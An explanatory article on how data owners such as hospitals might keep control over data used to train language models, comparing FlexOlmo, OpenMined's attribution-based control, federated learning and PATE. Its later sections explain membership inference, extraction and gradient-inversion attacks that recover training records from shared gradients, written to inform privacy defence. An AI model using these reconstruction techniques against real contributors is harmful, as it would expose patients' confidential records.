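# Can data owners keep control once their data shapes a model's outputs?

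## What would it take for a data owner to keep control?

Machine-learning models learn from data that somebody holds, such as a hospital's patient notes, a publisher's articles, or a company's records of how it works. A data owner, or contributor, is a person or organisation whose data contributes to a model. Several recent designs for AI systems are meant to let owners contribute without giving up control. Whether they succeed depends on which of several meanings of "control" is intended.

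A consortium might ask a hospital to contribute its patient notes to a shared medical language model, a program that predicts text. Doctors at many hospitals would use the model to draft letters or look for a diagnosis. Before agreeing, the hospital might ask for four powers. The first is to keep the notes confidential, so that no outsider learns what a patient's record contains. The second is to choose which uses the notes support, perhaps helping a doctor with a diagnosis but not helping an insurer set a premium. The third is to withdraw the notes and so end their influence on future outputs. The fourth is to receive credit, as payment or recognition, when an answer relies on its notes.

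Major medical institutions often decline AI partnerships over privacy and control, according to *Introduction to Attribution-Based Control (ABC)* by OpenMined, a non-profit foundation that develops open-source privacy software. In *Unlocking a Million Times More Data for AI*, Trask and Strahm compare today's AI to a giant blender that mixes everyone's data together and leaves owners with no say over it. They propose attribution-based control, which requires that owners can control which predictions their data supports and that users can control which sources contribute to the predictions they receive. Neither requirement mentions withdrawal, but an owner could in effect withdraw by refusing to support any future predictions.

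The "million times" in that title compares everything the world has digitised, including sensor readings and financial transactions, with the training sets of leading models. The ratio is much smaller for text alone. OpenMined's *AI's data scarcity problem can be solved through existing techniques* puts a year of human writing at roughly 3,500 times the largest training sets. That is still a great deal of data, and owners in the hospital's position hold much of it.

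### How training turns notes into weights

A language model computes with weights, which are numbers, often billions of them. Training sets their values. A program first splits each patient note into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the beginning of a note, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then calculates a loss, usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The lower that probability, the higher the loss. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.7, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6.

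The gradient says how to reduce that loss. It is a list with one number per weight, and each number measures how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. The training program moves every weight a small step the other way:

new weight = old weight − step size × gradient

In practice the program averages the gradients from a batch of notes, which may come from several hospitals, takes one step for the whole batch, and repeats this many thousands of times. The hospitals can also do part of the same arithmetic themselves. *Private Retrieval, Computing and Learning* (2021) describes the usual form of federated learning, in which each owner computes gradients on its own data and sends them, or an updated model, to a server that combines them.

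One hospital's contribution isn't stored in a separate part of the finished weights, since each note may have changed every weight a little. Each training step also depends on the earlier ones. Gradients are computed at the current weights, so one hospital's notes early in training change what the model learns from another hospital's notes later. Subtracting one hospital's gradients at the end would therefore not produce the model that would have resulted from training without its notes.

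In ordinary training, the hospital loses all four powers. Whoever trains the model receives the notes, and the weights may later reproduce parts of them. The same weights produce answers for both the doctor and the insurer, so the hospital must support every future prediction or none, which OpenMined calls use bundling. Deleting the hospital's files does not change the weights. The weights also contain no record of whose notes changed them, so there is no obvious basis for credit.

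### The copy problem and the addition problem

OpenMined traces these losses to two operations, copying and addition. The copy problem is older than language models. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) explains that sharing information gives the recipient control over its use, usually with no further technical limit on misuse. Legal or social sanctions may follow, but only after the misuse has happened.

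In April 2026, UK Biobank, a British charity that holds health data from volunteers, learned that sellers had listed its participants' data on Xianyu, a Chinese consumer marketplace. Hallam (2026), in *UK: Health data listed for sale on Alibaba in China*, reported that one listing covered 500,000 people. The data contained no names or addresses, and UK Biobank's *Oversight Committee Report* (2026) states that the charity believes nobody bought any. Every institution involved had signed an agreement that forbade such listings. In one case, a postgraduate who was not registered on the project had used a colleague's login to export the data. Alibaba, which owns the marketplace, removed the listings, but this did not retrieve the exported files.

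A consortium that gives its trained model to a partner likewise loses control over what the partner does with it, and the model's weights still carry the influence of the hospital's data. Trask and colleagues do not think anyone can truly solve the copy problem, but they argue that technical tools, together with law and social norms, can reduce the harm. The designs that promise control mostly try to avoid handing over a copy at all.

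Addition causes a different loss, which OpenMined illustrates with two sums, 1 + 6 = 7 and 2 + 5 = 7. Someone who sees only the 7 cannot tell which pair produced it. If one hospital's notes raise a weight by 1 and another's raise it by 6, the weight records only the total rise of 7. Training repeats such sums across billions of weights and many thousands of steps, and OpenMined concludes that tracing a prediction back through all of them by brute force is infeasible.

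The comparison to addition is good, but it overstates the case in two ways. First, a host, meaning whoever runs the combined model and could copy, alter or log what passes through it, might record the separate contributions as they arrive, so the 1 and the 6 would still be on file. Those records would help with simple sums, but less with steps that depend on one another. Second, billions of weights can preserve far more than a single total can, including whole passages of a patient's notes. Addition can therefore prevent an owner from tracing an answer to their data and still let an attacker recover a patient's diagnosis. OpenMined's later *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs* is more cautious, calling source-level attribution and later changes of permission "substantially more difficult" once weights have merged.

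This kind of addition also affects only one of the ways data reaches an answer. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) separates training data, which determines the weights, from input context, which is text the model receives along with a question. A note supplied as context is still a separate document when it reaches the model, so a system can log it, leave it out next time or refuse to supply it. These options account for much of the appeal of keeping data in a local database.

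### Three grades of leak

The mildest failure of confidentiality is membership inference, in which an attacker guesses whether a given record was in a model's training data. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes a simple version. Training lowers the model's loss on the records it uses, so the attacker calculates the loss on a candidate record and guesses "member" if it falls below a threshold. This gives only a yes or no, but if the training data came from a study of patients with a rare disease, a correct yes reveals that the person in the record has the disease.

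Extraction goes further, getting a model to reproduce text from its training data or from a database it consults. *Synthetic EHR Generators Should Be Audited Like LLMs* (2026) applies the standard definition to electronic health records (EHRs). A passage *s* is extractable with *k* tokens of context if the training data contains a *k*-token prompt *p* followed by *s*, and the model produces *s* when given *p* and made to choose the most probable token at every step. For a hospital, *p* might be the opening of a patient's record and *s* the part that names the illness.

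In a reconstruction attack, the attacker calculates a training record from numbers that training derived from it, either the finished weights or the gradients sent during training, and needs no generated text. Reconstruction from finished weights can require a lot of prior information. For example, one attack that NIST describes assumes the attacker already has information about all the other training records. Gradients are a more promising target, because a single gradient may come from only a few records.

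How much a medical model reveals about patients depends heavily on what the attacker already knows. In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026) continued the training of a nine-billion-weight model on 378,035 notes from 26,948 patients at small family practices, then asked it to write notes about particular patients. Given what an acquaintance might know, such as age, occupation and number of children, the model reproduced very little and revealed sensitive diagnoses no better than chance. When the prompt instead held the details on an appointment reminder (name, date of birth, visit date, provider and practice), 95.9% of the generated notes contained verbatim training text, drawn on average from almost three different notes about the patient. With these details, the model's disclosure of diagnoses scored 0.91 for abortion and 0.82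 for HIV, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Some of this overstates the harm. Ronaghi and colleagues trained only on data from patients with at least one sensitive diagnosis, to find an upper bound, and 36% of the reproduced tokens were template phrases such as "negative for chest pain". They could also trace reproduced passages to individual notes by searching the training data, so the addition problem does not rule out credit when a model copies text word for word and someone still has the originals.

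Other medical models leak less. *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models* (2026) tested a model that continues patients' health records and found no evidence that it could reliably reproduce a particular patient's history. More context improved its continuations about as much for patients outside the training data as for those in it, which suggests that the model relied on general medical patterns rather than memory. The clearest sign of memorisation was weak and came from random labels that the researchers had planted in patients' records. Part of the difference is probably that clinicians copy text from one note into the next, and models memorise repeated passages more readily. A hospital therefore cannot tell whether its notes will leak without testing the particular model.

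### Who might attack

Calling data safe means little without specifying whom it is safe from. Research on federated learning usually treats the server, the contributors and the people who use the result as separate parties, and designs that rely on protected hardware add the machines' operator.

| Attacker | In the hospital's case | What it can see | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curious server that follows the rules | The consortium's server, running the agreed program | Every update that hospitals send | Nothing |
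| Malicious server | The same server, running an altered program | Every update that hospitals send | The model it sends out and the training procedure |
| Another contributor | A second hospital | The versions of the model it receives | Its own updates |
| User who can only ask questions | A doctor, or anyone with a login | Answers | The wording of the questions |
| Operator of the hardware | A cloud company | Potentially everything in the machine's memory | The machine and the software around the model |

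A malicious server can learn more than a curious one. *The Federation Strikes Back* (2024) describes malicious servers that alter the weights they send to contributors, or even the structure of the model, which can make the returning updates more revealing. Contributors may also collude, so a hospital has to consider how many of the others could do so. One organisation may fill several rows of the table. For example, a consortium with its own data centre is both the server and the operator of the hardware. If it lets users download the model, they can inspect the weights directly instead of only asking the model questions.

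Protection against one attacker often does nothing against another. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) describes a system with strong guarantees against a malicious analyst who studies the finished model but possibly none against a malicious server. Trask and colleagues make a related distinction between input privacy and output privacy. With input privacy, the parties doing the computation learn nothing about the data. With output privacy, the people who receive the result cannot infer the data from it. The hospital needs both, because a model can reproduce notes for a stranger even if nothing leaked during training.

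### Guarantees and promises

Unlike a promise, a technical guarantee holds even if the other party wants to break it. If the hospital encrypts a file and keeps the key, the cloud company that stores the file cannot read it, even if its management later wants to. But if the consortium signs a contract not to serve insurers, it can still serve them, and the hospital may never find out.

A promise to delete data is useful, and checks can strengthen it. UK Biobank's older access model let approved researchers download data on condition that they deleted it when their project ended. After the sale listings, the oversight committee recommended removing the downloaded copies "as far as possible", with audits, and in August 2026 UK Biobank was arranging for two outside organisations to report on whether researchers had deleted their data. Such an audit can catch carelessness, but it cannot easily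 rule out a hidden copy. It also brings in another party that the owner has to trust, which Trask and colleagues call the recursive oversight problem.

One promise may also depend on another. A patient trusts the hospital, which trusts a software company, which may trust a cloud provider. Van Alstin (2026), in *Children’s hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model*, reports a lawsuit claiming that an American hospital let the maker of its transcription software take recordings of patients offsite and use them to improve its products. These are allegations, but they show that a dispute over a promise ends up in court, after the alleged misuse.

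Technical guarantees rest on assumptions, for instance that a chip works as its maker describes or that fewer than a certain number of contributors collude, and they may weaken or fail if those assumptions are wrong. Each guarantee also covers only what it states. In federated learning, the raw notes stay on the hospital's machines, but *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* points out that the basic method carries no formal guarantee of privacy, since an update can sometimes allow the server to infer a training example.

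Guaranteeing the hospital's four powers would be demanding. Confidentiality would require protecting the notes from the server and the hardware operator during the computation, then limiting what the answers reveal, for example with differential privacy. To choose uses, the hospital would have to hold something the model needs for each answer and be able to withhold it question by question. Withdrawal would require deleting every copy of the notes and removing their effect on every weight. Credit would require contributions that stay separate enough to measure and a record that the host cannot falsify.

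Trask and Strahm think attribution-based control can be achieved with existing components. The claim in OpenMined's position paper is more tentative because it depends on three hypotheses that still need empirical validation: that a network can separate common knowledge from knowledge specific to a source, that the source-specific knowledge can be divided further by owner, and that the separated parts can still work together efficiently.

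## How do designs that keep data with its owner work?

A hospital that will not send its notes to a consortium can still train part of a model on them and send that part instead. FlexOlmo, a language model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), works this way. Each data owner trains an expert, which is a part of the model that learns from that owner's data, and hands over the expert's weights. A host combines the experts into one model and can later drop any of them without retraining the rest. In other designs, the notes stay with the hospital, which receives questions through a service it runs and decides each time whether to answer.

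In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) trained their model on public web text and seven collections that stood in for private data: news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational texts, mathematics and Reddit posts. The researchers held all seven collections themselves, so the experiment tested the engineering but not whether a real data owner, such as a hospital, would take part.

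### Training beside a frozen model

A language model of this type represents each token as a list of numbers and changes that list layer by layer. In each layer, attention first mixes in information from other tokens. Then a feedforward network, a block of weights that works on one token at a time, transforms the result. FlexOlmo's experts are feedforward networks.

Every owner starts from the same public model, which has 7 billion weights in 32 layers. Shi and colleagues found that if each owner continues training a copy on its own data, the copies drift so far apart that they are difficult to merge. In their alternative, the hospital duplicates the feedforward network in every layer. It freezes the original network and the attention weights, then trains only the duplicate on its notes, while both networks contribute to every prediction.

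The duplicate therefore learns to work alongside the public model, which Shi and colleagues call an anchor. A news publisher trains its own duplicate beside the same frozen original, so the two experts should work together even though neither owner has seen the other's data. In a smaller version with four datasets, the merged model averaged 46.7 points out of 100 across 24 tasks. Without the anchored training, it averaged 38.8, barely above the public model's 36.9.

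Judging by the size of the full model, the hospital ends up with roughly 4.3 billion new weights to hand over. Training them takes a lot of text. Each expert in the experiment trained on 50 billion tokens, whereas all the family-practice notes in Ronaghi and colleagues' study would come to less than 0.4 billion tokens, even at 1,000 per note. A hospital could train on its notes many times, but repetition makes the model more likely to memorise them.

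A smaller expert may suit a hospital better. *FlexMoRE* (2026) replaces most of FlexOlmo's full-size experts with low-rank adapters, which store a change to a large table of weights as the product of two thin tables. A table of 4,096 by 4,096 has almost 17 million entries, while two thin tables of 4,096 by 16 have about 131,000 in total. With adapters derived from the existing experts, the model kept or improved its scores on most benchmarks while using a third of the memory.

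### Building a router without pooling the data

The router decides which experts process each token and with what weight. For each expert, it holds a row of numbers the same length as the list of numbers that represents the token. To score an expert, the router multiplies each number in that expert's row by the matching number in the token's list and adds up the results.

Developers normally train all the rows together, which requires everyone's data in one place. In FlexOlmo, each owner makes its own row. The hospital runs a sample of its documents (Shi and colleagues used 1,000 per dataset) through an embedding model, a program that turns each document into a list of numbers, with similar lists for documents on similar subjects. The average of those lists is the hospital's starting row. Training then adjusts the row along with the expert, while the public model's row stays frozen. Jiang,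 Chen and Pan (2026) object in *MetaMoE* that sharing such a row exposes the average embedding of the owner's private data. Because training adjusts the row, the host does not receive the exact average, but the row still derives from the hospital's documents.

The separate training has a further weakness. The hospital's row competes only with the public row and never with the publisher's. Any row that beats the public one on medical notes will do, including one that would also score highly on a news article about a hospital merger. Shi and colleagues therefore add a negative number, or bias, to each owner's score. A token goes to the hospital's expert only if

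hospital score + bias > public score

Suppose the bias is −0.5 and a token scores 1.3 for the hospital and 1.0 for the public model. The hospital's expert would get the token without the bias, but the bias lowers its score to 0.8, so the token goes to the public expert. The bias is meant to make each expert train only on text that is clearly its own, which should leave fewer conflicts after the merge. The benefit was modest, since leaving out the bias lowered the average from 46.7 to 45.8.

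To merge the experts, the host places them side by side in each layer and stacks their rows to form the router. No joint training is necessary. For a token with list *x*, the layer then computes

y = Σ softmax(r(x))ᵢ × Mᵢ(x), summed over the *k* experts with the highest scores

where r(x) is the set of router scores, Mᵢ(x) is the output of expert *i*, and *y* is the combined output. Softmax turns scores into positive weights that add up to 1, by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing by the total.

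Suppose a router activates the two highest-scoring experts for each token, and it scores one token 1.0 for the public expert, 2.0 for the hospital's and 0.5 for the news publisher's. It selects the hospital's expert and the public one. Since *e*² is about 7.39 and *e*¹ about 2.72, the hospital's weight is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 0.73. If the host removes the hospital's expert, the router selects the news publisher's instead.

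| Expert | Score | Weight with the hospital | Weight without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 1.0 | 0.27 | 0.62 |
| Hospital | 2.0 | 0.73 | removed |
| News | 0.5 | inactive | 0.38 |

These figures assume that the softmax covers only the two active experts, though the published formula doesn't specify this. If the softmax covered all three, the hospital's starting weight would be 0.63.

Removing an expert can also change what the other experts contribute. In the example, the news expert had no part in processing this token before the removal, and now it supplies more than a third of the layer's output. That output feeds the next layer, where the scores may change as well. The effect on whole tasks can still be small. When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert, performance on unrelated tasks hardly changed.

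Owners can also help the host tune the router after the merge. Each owner trains a small classifier to tell its documents from public ones, then uses it to find the public documents most like its own. The host tunes the router rows on these public documents, which raised the average score on 24 tasks from 46.7 to 47.8. The procedure Shi and colleagues set out uses only public documents for this tuning, although *DistMoE* (Singha, Biondi and colleagues, 2026) describes FlexOlmo's tuning as training on pooled private data.

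Later researchers have tried to improve the router. Singha and colleagues, who work on models that answer questions about images, argue that separately trained experts still drift from the anchor, so a score of 2.0 from one owner may not mean the same as 2.0 from another. They add a stage in which each owner recalibrates its expert and router against the public model, using its own data and some public data. Jiang and colleagues found that FlexOlmo's stand-ins tend to be near-duplicates. Choosing a more varied set raised FlexOlmo's accuracy on commonsense questions from 77.5% to 79.8% with the larger of two language models.

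Jiang and colleagues also say that the list of chosen public documents carries no private information. This seems too strong, because the choice depends on a classifier that the owner trained on private data. If the documents chosen for a clinic were mostly web pages about HIV, the host could guess what the clinic treats.

### How much performance does separation cost?

The full FlexOlmo model has eight experts, four of them active for any token. Shi and colleagues tested it on 31 tasks and reported an average improvement of 41% over the public model. The averages in their tables show smaller gains of 24% on the 31 tasks (from 42.4 to 52.4) and 30% on the 24 tasks (from 36.9 to 47.8). Their reported advantage of 10.1% over the best earlier method of merging models does match the tables.

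About half of the gain on the 31 tasks comes from mathematics, where the score rose from 8.2 to 48.5, and code, where it rose from 1.1 to 17.2. The public model could hardly do either. On nine sets of general multiple-choice questions, the score rose only from 68.7 to 70.8. Private data helps most in subjects that public data covers poorly. Some experts also outperform the merged model in their own subjects. The mathematics expert alone scored 53.1 in mathematics, and the creative-writing expert scored 67.5 at continuing poems, compared with 62.2 for the merged model. A contributor interested only in its own field might do better to keep its expert and use it alone.

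To estimate how much performance is lost by keeping the data apart, Shi and colleagues trained a similar model with no restrictions, on all the data at once. It scored 51.5 on the 24 tasks, against FlexOlmo's 47.8, but took twice as much computation to train. With the same computation as FlexOlmo, it could get through only half the data and scored 46.3. So keeping the data apart lowers the score by 3.7 points if computation is plentiful, and apparently not at all if it is scarce.

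FlexOlmo's advantage over earlier merging methods is less certain. Jiang and colleagues tested several methods on three sets of commonsense questions, each standing in for one owner's data. With the larger language model, FlexOlmo averaged 77.5%, while averaging the weights of the three separately trained models gave 80.5%. On images, FlexOlmo easily beat weight averaging, by 92.9% to 74.2% with the smaller image model. Jiang and colleagues were promoting a competing method and used much smaller training runs, so these results do not overturn the original ones. They suggest that the best way to merge depends on how different the owners' data are. Three sets of commonsense questions are far more alike than news and computer code, and the notes of two hospitals may be even more alike.

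### Handing over weights or keeping a switch

Ai2 (2025) quotes its chief executive, Ali Farhadi, as saying that a contributor "could just opt out of the system", but the host has to carry out the opt-out. FlexOlmo keeps patients' notes at the hospital, but once the hospital has sent its expert, the host has a copy of the weights and can run them, pass them on or examine them for traces of the notes. Deleting the expert mathematically guarantees that those weights no longer affect the model's answers, but the hospital has to rely on the host's promise to delete it and every backup.

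The hospital could in principle keep the expert on its own machines and let the host send requests to it. This could be slow, because FlexOlmo's router can choose the hospital's expert at any of 32 layers for every token. An answer of 300 tokens could need up to 9,600 exchanges, one after another. At 20 milliseconds each, the doctor would wait more than three minutes.

An older method would suit a live connection better. Branch-Train-Merge, the strongest of the earlier methods in Shi and colleagues' tests, keeps each owner's model whole and combines only the models' next-token probabilities. Each owner could run its own model and send one set of probabilities per token, which would reduce 9,600 exchanges to 300. The method scored 47.6 on the 31 tasks, compared with 52.4 for FlexOlmo and 42.4 for the public model. The 4.8-point gap between Branch-Train-Merge and FlexOlmo is a rough estimate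 of the quality owners would lose by keeping their weights on their own machines, although Shi and colleagues ran all the models themselves and did not test them over a network.

The hospital keeps control over how its data is used if the combined system needs something from it for each answer, which it can decline to provide. It can then refuse the insurer's question and answer the doctor's, or leave altogether without asking anybody to delete anything. However, the hospital has to keep its server running whenever somebody asks a question, and FlexOlmo doesn't require this.

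### Sending the question to the data

OpenMined has made this switch the centre of attribution-based control. To address the addition problem, it proposes replacing some of the addition with concatenation, which places contributions next to each other. Writing "1, 6" instead of 7 keeps both numbers visible and lets somebody remove the 6 later. FlexOlmo also concatenates when it stacks router rows and places experts side by side. But keeping the parts separate isn't enough to give data owners control, because whoever holds a copy of the whole model still decides how to use it. OpenMined therefore wants models to consult sources over a network instead of being files that people can copy.

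OpenMined's *What Is “Network Sourced” AI?* describes AI that draws on private repositories, whose owners set the terms on which insights are released. It contrasts this with open-source models, whose weights anyone can download, and closed models, which a single company runs. The essay compares releasing insights this way to titration, in which a chemist adds one liquid to another in small, measured amounts. A newspaper might share the evidence an investigation uncovered without sharing the article, and a hospital might share a conclusion about a group of scans without sharing the scans.

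The most developed design is federated retrieval. In retrieval, a system finds relevant documents and gives them to a language model along with the question. The federated form leaves each owner's documents in that owner's database. OpenMined's *Federating AI with Attribution-Based Control* describes how this works in Syft, the foundation's open-source software.

The hospital first converts its documents into embeddings and stores them in a private database on its own server. A doctor elsewhere then types a question, perhaps about an unusual reaction to a drug, and it goes only to the sources the doctor selects. The hospital's server applies input policies, which determine who may ask and how often, and output policies, which determine what may leave. An output policy might filter out patients' names or hold the result until a staff member approves it. The hospital can also charge a fee.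 Finally, the system places the results from different sources side by side, with their origins attached, and a language model writes the answer.

This makes both sides of attribution-based control concrete, since the doctor chooses the sources and each source chooses whether to respond. Crediting sources also becomes easier, because systems using retrieval can link the claims in an answer to particular documents (Hardinges and Bejan, 2026, *Attribution in the Age of AI*).

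How confidential the hospital's data stays depends on where the language model runs. If it runs on a company's server, that company receives the passages the hospital releases and could keep them. The hospital can refuse later queries but cannot take back passages it has already sent. A persistent user with many accounts might also collect much of the database one answer at a time, which is one reason to limit the number of queries. To reduce these risks, the hospital can run a language model itself and release only a written answer. The doctor's question may also expose confidential information, because it may describe a patient and every source that receives the question can read it.

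OpenMined suggests using enclaves when an answer must combine confidential passages from several sources. Enclaves are hardware-isolated areas meant to hide data and code even from the machine's operator. Before sharing its passages, each source could check an attestation, a statement signed by the hardware that identifies the code the enclave is running. The protection depends on the hardware being secure.

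Cryptography can replace some of that trust in hardware. In additive secret sharing, owners split each number into random-looking pieces and give the pieces to different servers. Suppose two hospitals want to add 12 and 30 without revealing either number. They use arithmetic in which numbers start again from 0 after 99. The first hospital splits 12 into 85 and 27, which add up to 112 and so count as 12. The second splits 30 into 41 and 89. One server receives 85 and 41, which make 26. The other receives 27 and 89, which make 16. The servers publish 26 and 16, and anyone can add them to get 42. Neither server's operator learns a hospital's number unless the two operators collude.

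OpenMined notes that this technique can also enforce decisions by a group. If a computation needs pieces from every hospital, any one of them can stop it by withholding its piece, and no host can override that. Addition is easy to do this way, but a language model also needs a great many multiplications and other operations. These require the servers to exchange more messages, which makes private computation much slower than ordinary computation.

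### Letting models vote

Data owners can also each train their own model and release only the result of a vote among the models. PATE (Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles), by Nicolas Papernot and colleagues, uses this approach. Suppose 100 hospitals each train a model, called a teacher, to recognise pneumonia on X-rays. For a new X-ray, 80 teachers vote for pneumonia and 20 against. An aggregator adds a little random noise to both totals and announces only which noisy total is larger.

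The noise provides differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one record can change what a computation releases, set by a number ε. One patient's X-ray can affect only one hospital's teacher, so it can change at most one vote. If that vote changed, the totals would be 79 and 21, and the announcement would almost certainly be the same. With totals of 51 and 49, the noise might well reverse the result, so PATE works best when the teachers largely agree.

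Every announcement reveals slightly more about the data, which limits how many questions the teachers can answer for a given ε. PATE therefore uses the votes to label a set of public examples and trains a new model, the student, on those labels. The student can answer any number of questions with no further loss of privacy. When users question the teachers directly, a hospital can withdraw by not voting. It loses that control once the student has learned from the votes, because its influence is then in the student's weights, together with everyone else's.

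OpenMined values PATE for attribution as well as privacy, because each teacher belongs to an identifiable source. These aims partly conflict. An aggregator that records the votes can credit the hospitals that voted with the majority, but publishing the votes would remove the protection the noise provides. PATE can therefore be used to credit contributors only if they trust someone to keep a private record of the votes.

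On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, OpenMined reports 98.5% accuracy for PATE against 99.2% for a model with no privacy protection. This is weak evidence about language models, because recognising a digit takes one vote among ten options, while a written answer involves hundreds of choices, each among tens of thousands of tokens. Teachers would probably agree less often, and every token would use up some of the privacy limit.

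### Can knowledge be separated by source?

The first of OpenMined's three untested hypotheses, the General Separability Hypothesis, is that a neural network can separate common knowledge from knowledge specific to a source. Grammar and arithmetic appear almost everywhere and belong to nobody, so they can be stored in shared weights, while a company's manufacturing process should stay with the one source it appears in. OpenMined suggests using differential privacy to separate the two. Training with it suppresses whatever depends on only a few sources, and that knowledge would go into source-specific sections instead.

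The main evidence that a model can keep much of its factual knowledge outside its weights comes from RETRO, a 2022 model that looks up text in an external database while it writes. With 7.5 billion weights, it matched the performance of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. But a single laboratory held RETRO's whole database and trained the model on text of the same kind, so the result is little evidence of how well the design would work when many owners each hold part of the data.

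The Source-specific Separability Hypothesis concerns that division among owners. FlexOlmo provides some support, since its experts were trained separately and the host can remove them one at a time. However, its datasets covered different subjects, and its router chooses experts by subject. Two hospitals with similar patients would produce similar experts and similar rows in the router. The router might then choose between them almost arbitrarily, so an answer might depend on one hospital's expert when the other's would have done equally well. The two owners' weights would still be separate, but the knowledge in them would overlap, making it harder to tell whose data an answer needed.

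The third, the Source-specific Synthesizability Hypothesis, is that parts from different sources can work together efficiently. FlexOlmo's scores are encouraging here too. Knowledge that no single source has is harder to capture. If 50 hospitals have each seen two patients with the same rare side effect, a model trained on all 100 cases might learn the pattern, while 50 separate experts might each have too few cases to distinguish it from chance. A strict differential privacy limit could also remove the pattern from the shared weights. OpenMined acknowledges a tension between keeping sources apart and learning patterns that run across them. It cites an experiment in which accuracy on handwritten digits fell from 98.69% to 96.29% when separate parties with different kinds of data trained models and averaged them.

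### What was in use by late 2026

In August 2025 Ai2 was inviting organisations with sensitive data to become FlexOlmo's first partners. The clearest sign of uptake since then is a Danish national project that, according to Ai2, has adopted and adapted the architecture. Ai2 (2026) reports that the smaller components of the project's version, FlexMoRE, allow a modular model to run on consumer hardware. The adopters are other model builders, so this does not yet show that hospitals or companies will contribute confidential data and later exercise their right to leave.

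OpenMined has working software and is recruiting users. Its *The missing layer for collective intelligence* lists four networks that OpenMined supports for publishers, genomics researchers, creators and AI auditors. The offer to publishers is the closest to the design described above. *for Publishers* promises that content will stay on the publisher's own servers, that setup takes less than 30 minutes, and that publishers can revoke access instantly. Publishers set a price for each type of user, for example nothing for readers' bots and 0.05 cents per query for trading bots. A million queries from trading bots would then earn $500. The programme is still in beta, as is OpenMined's *Talk to the World*, which makes news organisations' content available through AI chat services and lets them track use and revenue. OpenMined gives no figures there for queries answered or money paid.

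Publishers can already sell access in a simpler way. Digiday describes a licensing deal with Bria, an AI company that gathers publishers' content, estimates how much of each publisher's work went into a given output, and splits the revenue equally with the publisher. Publishers choose what to license, but Bria holds the content and measures its use with its own method. Publishers must rely on Bria's measurements for credit, and they cannot block an individual answer.

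A network of live sources would need far more participants than a beta programme has to be useful, and each has little reason to join before the others do. OpenMined considers the basic protocol finished but says that standards bodies and rating systems will eventually have to establish whom to trust. Trask and Strahm propose a programme to build the network, modelled on ARPANET, the US government project that preceded the internet.

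## What can be reconstructed from the updates sent in federated learning?

A FlexOlmo contributor hands over a finished expert once. In federated learning, all the hospitals train one shared set of weights, and in every round each hospital sends the server an update computed only from its own notes. The server can sometimes reconstruct the notes from the update, which researchers call gradient inversion. This works very well on short texts in small batches, but it is much less clear how well it would work on long clinical notes in large batches.

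### A round of federated averaging

The standard method is federated averaging. At the start of a round, the server sends every hospital the current weights. Each hospital trains on its own notes, taking one or more steps, and returns its new weights. The server averages them and begins the next round with the result. Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Novel Federated Learning Framework for Defending Against Gradient Inversion Attacks*, give the usual formula, which counts hospitals with more data more heavily:

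new weight = Σ (nᵢ / n) × wᵢ, summed over the hospitals

Here wᵢ is the value that hospital *i* returns for the weight, nᵢ is its number of records, and *n* is the total number of records. Suppose a hospital with 3,000 records returns 0.8 and one with 1,000 records returns 0.4. The new weight is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.4, or 0.7.

The server has the weights it sent out, so it can subtract them from the weights a hospital returns. If the hospital took one gradient step, the difference is the gradient multiplied by minus the step size, and the server can calculate the gradient exactly. Researchers call this one-step method FedSGD, and most attacks assume it. After several steps, the difference is a sum of gradients, each computed at slightly different weights.

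### How a gradient reveals its input

A neuron in a linear layer multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results, and adds one more number, the bias. Let *e* be the error at that neuron, meaning how fast the loss would rise if the neuron's output rose. Raising a weight changes the output in proportion to the input it multiplies, so the gradient for that weight is *e* times the input. Raising the bias changes the output one for one, so its gradient is *e* itself. Dividing one by the other returns the input:

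weight gradient / bias gradient = (e × input) / e = input

Suppose a patient's record is (3, 1), for three earlier admissions and one allergy, and the error is 0.5. The weight gradients are (1.5, 0.5) and the bias gradient is 0.5. The server divides the weight gradients by the bias gradient and gets (3, 1) without guessing. This works on the first layer of a network, where the input is the record itself. In a deeper layer, the division returns only the output of the earlier layers.

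If the batch also includes a second patient, (1, 5), with the same error, that record alone would give (0.5, 2.5) and 0.5. The hospital averages the gradients over the batch and sends (1, 1.5) and 0.5. When the server divides the first by the second, it gets (2, 3), which is the average of the two patients and matches neither. The server can't determine whether the real records were (3, 1) and (1, 5) or, say, (4, 0) and (0, 6). If the errors differ, the result is a weighted average, which is no easier to separate into individual records. OpenMined's addition problem applies here too, but in this case it protects the hospital.

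The protection is incomplete because a layer contains many neurons. The errors differ between neurons, so each neuron provides a different mixture of the same records. An attacker needs something more to separate the records, such as knowledge of what real records look like, a fixed vocabulary, or the ability to choose the weights.

### Guessing until the gradients match

*Deep Leakage from Gradients* (Zhu, Liu and Han, 2019) made the problem widely known. It showed that an attacker could recover images pixel by pixel and text token by token from shared gradients, which many people had believed safe to exchange. The attacker starts with a random guess at the record and computes the gradient it would produce. The attacker then adjusts the guess to bring that gradient closer to the one the hospital sent, and repeats the process thousands of times.

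The original code attacked a small, simple image network. Later researchers extended gradient matching to larger images by favouring guesses that look like natural photographs. Text is harder because words, unlike pixels, can't be changed by small amounts. The best match may be a vector between those for "liver" and "kidney" that doesn't correspond to any word.

### Testing every word in the vocabulary

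*DAGER* (2024) uses the fixed vocabulary to the attacker's advantage. It targets transformers, the design behind most language models. In a transformer's first attention layer, the gradient is a table of numbers where each column is a mixture of the vectors for the tokens in the batch.

If each token's vector has three numbers and the batch contains only the tokens (3, 1, 0) and (1, 5, 0), every mixture of the two ends in 0. The server can go through the vocabulary and reject any token that doesn't end in 0, such as (2, 0, 1). A token at (2, 3, 0) would pass this test despite not being in the batch, but a vocabulary is finite, and a wrong token is very unlikely to lie exactly on the plane that contains the mixtures.

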